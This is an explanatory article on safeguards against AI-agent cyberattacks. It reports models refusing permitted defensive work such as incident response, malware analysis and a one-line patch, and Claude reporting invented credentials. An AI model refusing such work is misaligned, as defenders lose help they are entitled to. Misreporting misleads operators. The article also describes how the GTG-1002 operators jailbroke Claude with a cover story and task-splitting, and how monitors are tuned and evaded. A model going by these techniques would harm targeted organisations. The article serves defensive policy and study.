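# Safeguards against cyberattacks run by AI agents: limiting targets and detecting misuse

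## How AI agents carry out cyber operations, and where they can be stopped

An *AI agent* is a language model that calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or someone stops it. A *tool call* is the agent's request to run a command, open a connection or use another program. With the right tools, an agent can conduct a cyberattack. During 2025 and 2026, agents went from helping human hackers write scripts to carrying out most steps of an intrusion themselves.

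Defenders use the same skills. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the holes before a criminal finds them, and a tester's agent scans networks and tries passwords much as a criminal's agent does. Security specialists call such skills *dual use*. Removing them from a model would also take them away from defenders, so most safeguards instead focus on who is asking, which systems the agent may access, what its machine can connect to, and what monitoring would detect.

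### The parts of an operation

Every operation has an *operator*, the person or group directing the agent, honest or not. The model usually belongs to a *provider*, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that runs it in data centres and can see or refuse requests to it. Software called a framework or scaffolding connects the operator to the model. It passes instructions to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, records progress and repeats the cycle. The tools are mostly ordinary security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operator also needs accounts with the provider and a target.

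What a provider can see and control depends on where these parts run. Some providers host the whole agent, including the loop and the tools. Often, though, the provider hosts only the model, and the framework runs on the operator's computer and sends the model a request over the internet at each round. The provider can then read the conversation, including any tool results the framework sends back, but the commands run on a machine it does not control. An operator can also download an *open model*, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on private hardware, where no provider can see any of the agent's activity.

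### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The main account of the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

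The attackers had built a framework that connected Claude to open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside programs to a language model. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, reports that the tools ran on penetration-testing servers operated by the attackers. The attackers therefore controlled the machines that carried out the attacks, while Anthropic hosted the model.

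Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, and the operators got around this by posing as security firms doing defensive tests and by cutting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is a *jailbreak*. Once past them, the campaign went through six stages, most of which any human intruder would recognise:

1. Target selection. A human operator entered a target, and the framework set Claude to work on several targets in parallel.
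2. Reconnaissance. The agent catalogued each target's services and login systems and looked for weak points. In one successful intrusion it also mapped the internal network and picked out the databases worth attacking.
3. Finding a way in. The agent looked for a vulnerability, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. It then wrote up its findings, and a human decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
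4. Credential theft and lateral movement. The agent collected passwords and certificates from systems it had entered and tried them on others, working deeper into the network. Humans approved the use of stolen credentials on especially sensitive systems.
5. Data theft. The agent pulled records out of databases and sorted them by intelligence value, and a human approved what to take away.
6. Documentation. The agent kept structured notes throughout, so that an operator could resume after a break. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

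In Anthropic's sample timings, finding and exploiting one vulnerability took one to four hours of the agent's time and two to ten minutes of the human's. Emptying a database took two to six hours of the agent's time and five to twenty minutes of the human's. Anthropic estimated from the tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work across the campaign. At the peak, the agents sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could have typed them. But Anthropic does not define a unit of tactical work or show a calculation, so the percentage is a rough judgement of who did the hands-on work.

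The agents were also unreliable. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the problem is shrinking quickly. They note that bug-reporting programmes received many reports of invented flaws in 2025, but that by 2026 the open-source software project Curl was receiving more reports with confirmed vulnerabilities than before AI.

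The cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity then triggered Anthropic's detection. Anthropic does not say which detector flagged the activity or how long the attackers had been active by then. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

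### What critics found unproved

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders use to search their own networks. Beaumont added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing products already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the attackers' tools. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those without such agreements still have to take Anthropic's account on trust.

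The attribution to China also drew doubts. The trade publication SC Media noted that the report did not explain how the attribution was made and that no government agency had publicly corroborated it at the time. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a state group wanting stealth would choose a closely watched American model over a private one of its own. To support the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups and the fact that the operators kept office hours and took weekends off.

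Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised the most relevant objection to the 80–90% figure. She said outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had accelerated, which ones standard tools would have done anyway, or how often humans had to step in. A network scanner also runs for hours without human help, so the figure is much less striking if much of the AI's share consisted of starting scanners that a script could have started.

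Klein described the campaign more modestly than the headlines did, calling it the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen but "not fully automatic". Klein said the hardest part had been building the framework, which took human labour. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. None of these critics showed that the intrusions did not happen. It was unclear how much the AI had contributed, but newer tests have made that question less pressing.

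### What public models can do in late 2026

The strongest public models can now run an entire intrusion without human help, at least with their safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage.

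The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the network was smaller than a typical company's, no security team was on duty, and an early configuration error exposed internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model was better at breaking in than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was almost the same, at 52% against 51%.

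The framework has also become easy to get. Klein called it the hardest part of the 2025 campaign, but a year later anyone can download public frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the same scaffolding, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The centre blamed the spread of these frameworks, along with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. It also said the attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses.

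### Seven places to stop an operation

Defenders can interrupt an operation at seven points. Who controls each point depends on where the agent runs. The right-hand column assumes the arrangement in the GTG-1002 case, where the operator runs the framework and tools and the provider serves the model.

| Control point | Agent on the provider's machines | Agent on the operator's machines, using a provider's model |
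|---|---|---|
| Access: who may use the model, and with what permissions | Provider | Provider |
| Allowed activities: which kinds of cyber work the model will do | Provider | Provider; an honest operator can add limits |
| Targets: which systems the agent may act against | Provider can block connections to systems whose owners have not agreed | Operator; the provider can refuse a request but cannot block a connection |
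| Environment: what the agent's machine can reach | Provider | Operator |
| Live monitoring: watching one session as it runs | Provider sees the conversation, the commands and the network traffic | Provider sees the conversation; the operator sees the rest |
| Cross-account monitoring: linking sessions and customers | Provider, among its own customers | Provider, among its own customers |
| Investigation: working out what happened and acting on it | Provider, with full logs | Provider, with whatever conversations it has stored; the operator holds the other evidence |

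GTG-1002 got past most of these safeguards. The group had accounts, so access controls did not stop it, and it got around the limits on activities by claiming to be testing clients' security. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone checked whether the supposed clients had agreed to a test. Such a check would have exposed the cover story. The agents ran in the attackers' own environment. Reviewing tasks one at a time was of little use because the operators had designed each one to look legitimate. The activity was detected only after it had gone on for some time, and that detection led to the investigation.

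Providers have since strengthened the safeguards they control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI therefore limits cyber help more strictly for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and uses more context when monitoring them.

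The right-hand column is less worrying for honest operators. A company testing its own network can enforce limits on targets and environment itself, and it has reason to, because agents sometimes stray even without a malicious operator, as OpenAI disclosed about an AISI exercise in July 2026. A criminal operator will not enforce such limits, so the attack can be stopped only at the points the provider controls. If the criminal runs an open model on private hardware, Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn, the attack is out of reach of any model provider or cloud host. Only the target's defenders can still notice it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also describe how attackers already spread their steps over several models and platforms, so that no single company sees enough to recognise the whole attack.

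### Recall, false positives and thresholds

A *monitor* is a separate system that scores an agent's traffic or behaviour for signs of misuse. The *alert threshold* is the chosen score at which the monitor raises an alarm or cuts the session off. At that threshold, *recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

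Suppose a provider handles 1,010 sessions in a day, 10 of which are attacks and 1,000 legitimate work, and a monitor gives each session a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor flags 8 attacks and 100 legitimate sessions. Recall is 80%, the false-positive rate is 10%, and staff get 108 alerts, of which 8 are real. With the threshold at 0.9, it flags 5 attacks and 10 legitimate sessions. Recall falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to 1%, but a third of the 15 alerts are real.

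Attacks on a large commercial service are presumably much rarer than one session in a hundred, which makes it harder to catch them without raising too many false alarms. With 10 attacks among a million honest sessions, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms. A low threshold would flag penetration testers and other defenders most often, because their honest sessions look most like attacks.

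## Deciding which cyber work to allow, watch or block

A provider's staff use its cyber policy to settle unusual cases and answer appeals. Its engineers use the policy to train *classifiers*, automated systems that sort requests as they arrive. A classifier can only apply a rule that depends on something it can detect. Anthropic's rules depend mostly on what the user wants done, while OpenAI's depend on whether the user means harm and has permission from the owner of the target system.

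### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 therefore needed safeguards that would keep the public from using those skills but leave the model useful for other work. In July Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

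| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; tampering with logs to hide an intrusion | Attackers gain far more than defenders do | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in); moving from one compromised machine to the next | Professionals do this daily, but it imitates an attack, and only the context separates the two | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
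| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Most use is defensive | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Patching known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | It improves security, with little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. These classifiers don't cover cheating in games, solving captchas, or scams that involve no hacking.

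A rule about content is hard to evade by lying about one's purpose, since ransomware counts as ransomware whatever the user says it is for. The GTG-1002 operators' cover story should not have helped them under these categories, because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block penetration testing for everyone. As a result, honest testers also cannot use the model for much of their job.

The rule is also weak when an attacker needs only ordinary programming. OpenAI found that a Korean-language malware operation had asked its models for help with browser extensions, a sample App Store privacy policy and cryptocurrency wallets. A list of dangerous topics would not have flagged any of these requests.

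### Which flaws a model may look for

Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify, since defenders can't fix a flaw until someone finds it. For Fable 5, Anthropic bases the decision on what other models can do. It treats a search as low-risk if many widely available models can find the flaw, because blocking Fable 5 would barely slow an attacker and would deprive defenders of a useful tool. If other models can't easily find the flaw, Anthropic considers the search "high-uplift" and aims to block it. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit writing regardless of how easily other models can find the flaw, because an attacker can build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a newly released patch.

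Within days of the launch, Anthropic used this comparison to defend itself. Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

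By Anthropic's rule, then, the researchers had unlocked nothing special. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research, took a similar view, calling the behaviour the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day, according to the training organisation SANS. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that it would also flag routine coding and debugging more often.

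The comparison makes sense in principle but is awkward to apply. A classifier has to judge the request before anyone knows which flaw the model will find, and the right answer changes whenever another company releases a better model. Anthropic soon adopted a simpler rule. Any user may search for flaws in *source code*, the text that programmers write, starting with Claude Opus 5 in July and then Fable 5.1 in September. The classifiers still block searches in *compiled binaries*, the machine-readable files that most software companies ship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that attackers often have no access to the source code, so searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique.

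A classifier can usually distinguish source code from a binary, so the newer rule is much easier to apply. It is also cruder, because attackers can download the source code of any open-source program, while a company that wants to check a product it has bought may have only the binary. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule also favours software makers who share only binaries.

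### OpenAI's rule on intent and authorisation

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy applies to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security users. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

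OpenAI's terms for the programme contain a longer version, which lists typical abuses such as credential theft, malware and denial-of-service attacks. It exempts defensive work, education, research and authorised testing, provided the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give practical help to an abuser.

Under this policy, an exploit that is legitimate during a testing contract can be abusive once the contract ends. The security profession judges hacking in roughly the same way, so penetration testers aren't suspect just for doing their job. The policy also lets OpenAI act on requests that look harmless in themselves. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI disabled all the accounts, although many of the requests could have come from any software developer.

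A prompt doesn't show whether a user has legitimate intent or permission. The user can only claim to have them, as the GTG-1002 operators did. A model that accepts such claims is easy to fool, but rejecting them means refusing honest users. How readily a model accepts them is partly an unintended result of training. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which the company had released only weeks earlier.

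OpenAI and Anthropic are closer in practice than their policies suggest. When OpenAI described its access levels in mid-2026, it intended the default version of GPT-5.5 for work such as code review, patching and threat modelling. It reserved penetration testing and exploit development for a specialised model with stronger verification. OpenAI therefore decides what to allow an unknown user by the content of the request, much as Anthropic does. Anthropic, in turn, says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation.

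OpenAI relies more on watching. For most customers of its programming interface, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated systems that look for suspicious activity across a customer's traffic and temporarily suspend access once it passes certain thresholds. A business that labels its individual end users can keep one user's activity from cutting off access for everyone. For customers with *zero data retention*, meaning their conversations are not stored, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review afterwards.

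*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing refusals on the technical substance of a request rather than its topic or the user's intentions. The researchers, from the security company Irregular and the University of Zurich, argue that broad topic bans restrict defenders too much and fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it up. They would assess each request on five dimensions: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how complex the work is, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it.

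Policy writers can easily overlook how often legitimate users make a request. Blocking something that administrators ask for all day does far more damage than blocking something they ask for once a year. The framework leaves out stated intent by design, so it can't distinguish a hired tester from a thief who asks for the same exploit.

### The safety margin

A provider's classifiers will misjudge some requests near its lines, wherever it draws them. To allow for this, Anthropic knowingly blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. A request then has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. This in effect lowers the alert threshold so that fewer harmful requests get through.

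Anthropic also justifies the margin as a defense against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a request only slightly past the point where the classifiers would normally stop it. If the classifiers start blocking well before requests become dangerous, a narrow jailbreak unlocks something harmless. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a narrow jailbreak. The argument is reasonable for such jailbreaks, but one that works across many kinds of request would get past the margin and unlock dangerous requests too.

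For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. When the system blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The user therefore usually gets a weaker answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request.

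### What defenders lose

The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its responders tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models. They had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

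Log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's benign list, so at least by its standards, the blocks were mistakes. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that proprietary models from the leading American companies are dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may flag the defender's account or refuse to examine malicious code.

thezvi understood that the team had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and blamed Hugging Face for not applying to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for verified security users. It is fair to expect a company to apply in advance, but applying is little help to one that learns of the problem during an attack, because the programme aims to answer applications within seven business days.

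One case can't show how often this happens. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, took 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate varied greatly by task:

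- 43.8% for hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it
- 34.3% for malware analysis
- 22.7% for vulnerability assessment
- 18.9% for incident response
- none for log analysis

The researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the share of flat refusals was lower. The study also tested 2024 models on single prompts, and did not test the separate classifiers that now guard models like Fable 5. Its figures are therefore better evidence of which tasks are affected than of how often defenders are blocked today.

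Surprisingly, the models in the study refused more often when students mentioned that they were authorised, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of the time in those cases, against 11.6% otherwise. Students may have mentioned authorisation more when asking for something that sounded dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, since a refused prompt can succeed on a second try without any change. Still, the result fits the researchers' guess that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. That would be a problem for any policy that relies on a model to judge authorisation from what the user types.

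Fable 5 drew similar complaints at its launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, told followers that it rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8.

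Anthropic had said that its safeguards would reroute requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both accounts can be true. If security work made up 3% of all sessions and the classifiers rerouted every one of them, the overall figure would still be under 5%. A provider that wants to know how much its safeguards hinder defenders has to measure their sessions separately.

Some defenders are already reducing their reliance on these models. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies towards products that combine several models and towards open models that they host themselves. Bianco (2026) supports this shift in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's threat-research group, and argues that restrictive models slow down live incident response while attackers work without constraints. The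 shift also means that the providers can no longer see that work.

### How the providers have responded

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called the model's safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal", SC Media reported, and it has loosened them since. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5, released in July, to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. On the FrontierBench benchmark, safety classifiers went off 42% of the time with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5, according to thezvi. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September.

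These comparisons all use Fable 5 as the baseline. It was the strictest model Anthropic had released, so large reductions are unsurprising. In a more direct test, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many each newer model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

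Safeguards still block some benign work. In October Anthropic warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by ordinary users, although its July list had classed reverse engineering of malware as benign. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it while it was making the fix, even though patching an identified flaw is one of the clearest examples of benign work on Anthropic's list.

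Anthropic has also responded by giving defenders the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a business customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. This would help the engineer with the one-line fix, if the engineer's employer buys the right plan, but it would not have helped Hugging Face read its attack logs.

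OpenAI likewise admits that its checks may flag legitimate security work while it is calibrating them. It expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. Customers can appeal a seven-day suspension to regain access sooner.

### One port scan, three requesters

A *port scan* shows which services a computer is running by trying to connect to its numbered ports and recording which ones respond. Suppose three users ask a model, in identical words, to scan a company's public web server. The first is a student practising for a course who hasn't asked the company for permission, the second is a tester the company has hired, and the third is an anonymous account that gives no reason.

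Under Anthropic's categories, scanning a publicly accessible system is low-risk dual use for all three users. Each will probably get the scan, though there is a fair chance that the safety margin blocks it. The tester might reduce their chances by mentioning penetration testing, since it is on the high-risk list and could lead the classifier to block the request. If the scan finds an outdated login page and the users ask for help breaking in, Fable 5 should refuse all of them, including the tester.

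OpenAI's policy allows the tester to go ahead, as long as the contract covers that server. The student's case is less clear. A scan alone compromises nothing, so it doesn't obviously meet the definition of abuse, but the education exemption doesn't cover targeting live systems without authorisation. A sensible reviewer would tell the student to scan a practice machine instead.

The policy doesn't determine how to treat the anonymous account until someone finds out who is behind it. OpenAI could allow the scan, watch what follows, and suspend the account if the user starts guessing passwords. But the student and the anonymous user can both claim that the company hired them, so OpenAI needs evidence from outside the conversation to treat the real tester differently.

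## Verifying users and granting access in tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic both collect that evidence by asking security professionals to apply for verified access. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept security rules, and the provider then relaxes some of its cyber safeguards for their accounts. The provider can keep the safeguards strict for everyone else because the professionals they obstruct most can apply for access.

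On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a revised programme that merged two earlier schemes. Project Glasswing had given selected organisations access to the Claude Mythos models, and the other had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Members of every tier can use the same models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The tiers differ in which work the safeguards allow and who may apply. In the table below, a *red team* is a group that attacks an organisation, with its consent, to test its defences.

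| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
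| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

To get Specialized Access, even a company that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems, and must list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access.

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Membership changes only the cyber safeguards, so others, such as those on biology, still apply in full. Anthropic also warns members that its classifiers will sometimes block work that their tier allows.

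### From application to working access

One administrator applies for the whole organisation, using the account the team will use, because approval doesn't cover the organisation's other accounts. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply a legal name, address and business registration number. Customers who use Claude through a large cloud company also link their cloud account and run a command to prove that they administer it.

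For Defense Access, the applicant then describes their security work and accepts the terms. Red Team Access requires outside evidence, which varies with the kind of applicant. Anthropic asks an established testing firm for one of the following, in the firm's own name:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
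- a recent credit for finding a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST

A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with recognised certifications. It must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team submits proof of the company's security programme and of the team's experience. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

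The security conditions are meant to prevent unapproved people from using approved access. Many programs identify themselves to the provider with an *API key*, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, it will also need *phishing-resistant* authentication, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends instead that programs prove where they are running to receive a short-lived credential.

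Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant authentication, company email accounts, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outbound network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic's instructions on API keys conflict. The application checklist for Red Team Access calls for replacing keys every seven days, while the setup steps require the organisation to turn API keys off.

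Anthropic reviews each Specialized application together with the US government. While it considers a request for a higher tier, it grants any lower tier that the applicant qualifies for. Anthropic can refuse even honest applicants. It considers whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

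The two-day target for Defense Access is a clear improvement on the earlier seven business days, but it would still have been too slow for Hugging Face's responders.

On Anthropic's business products, approved access takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to a particular workspace or role. In the two higher tiers, the administrator can add only people on the team named in the application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 people, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. The cheaper Team plan has no such controls, and Defense Access turns on automatically for every user, including those who do no security work.

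Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It requires most members to let it store their conversations so that it can more easily detect violations.

### Work for clients

Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, as well as independent bug hunting. Testing firms are paid to test other people's systems, so they need a second approval for each service they sell.

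Anthropic accepts applications for *managed services*, in which the applicant's staff operate Claude and give customers only finished work, such as a report the staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model, which would in effect pass verified access to people Anthropic hasn't checked. A member who serves customers without approval can lose access altogether.

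OpenAI also bars ordinary members from using their access for customers, and has a separate partner programme for client work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that access doesn't transfer from the approved partner to the customer. Depending on the work, OpenAI may require a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight.

### OpenAI's route from Trusted Access to Daybreak

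OpenAI started its programme eight months before Anthropic's revision. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI planned to relax restrictions for users who had established their identity and trustworthiness, and invited some security teams to apply for even more permissive models. By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber.

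On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A separate classifier can block a request, or the model itself can refuse it because it was trained to. Blue members could use GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, but the model could still refuse their requests. Red members got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates for advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose persistent refusals researchers had complained about, completed 57.3%. Blue therefore made almost no difference for this kind of offensive work. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with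 malware analysis or incident response, which OpenAI recommends it for.

OpenAI has since limited its strongest models to fewer members. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users need Red for the same reduction on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals at the August launch. Individuals can no longer apply for it, though a few may still have it as an exception.

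Access to the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval on top of Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within an authorised scope. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concerns that attackers could use it to supercharge cyberattacks.

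OpenAI's steps for verifying an organisation resemble Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona checks the business's identity, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility. Organisations must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. By default, programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that OpenAI has approved.

The looser safeguards are off by default, even after OpenAI approves access. An administrator must enable them for particular users or projects, and people who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with a ChatGPT account must also switch them on before making a request. Much of a member's routine work therefore stays under the standard safeguards.

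Individuals applying for Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key. If they remove their last qualifying key, they can lose their approval, and must verify their identity again to get it back.

The main difference between the programmes is that Anthropic varies only the work it permits, while OpenAI also varies the model it provides. An independent researcher with a paid personal plan can get Mythos 5.1 for malware analysis, but can't apply for looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

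### Project Glasswing

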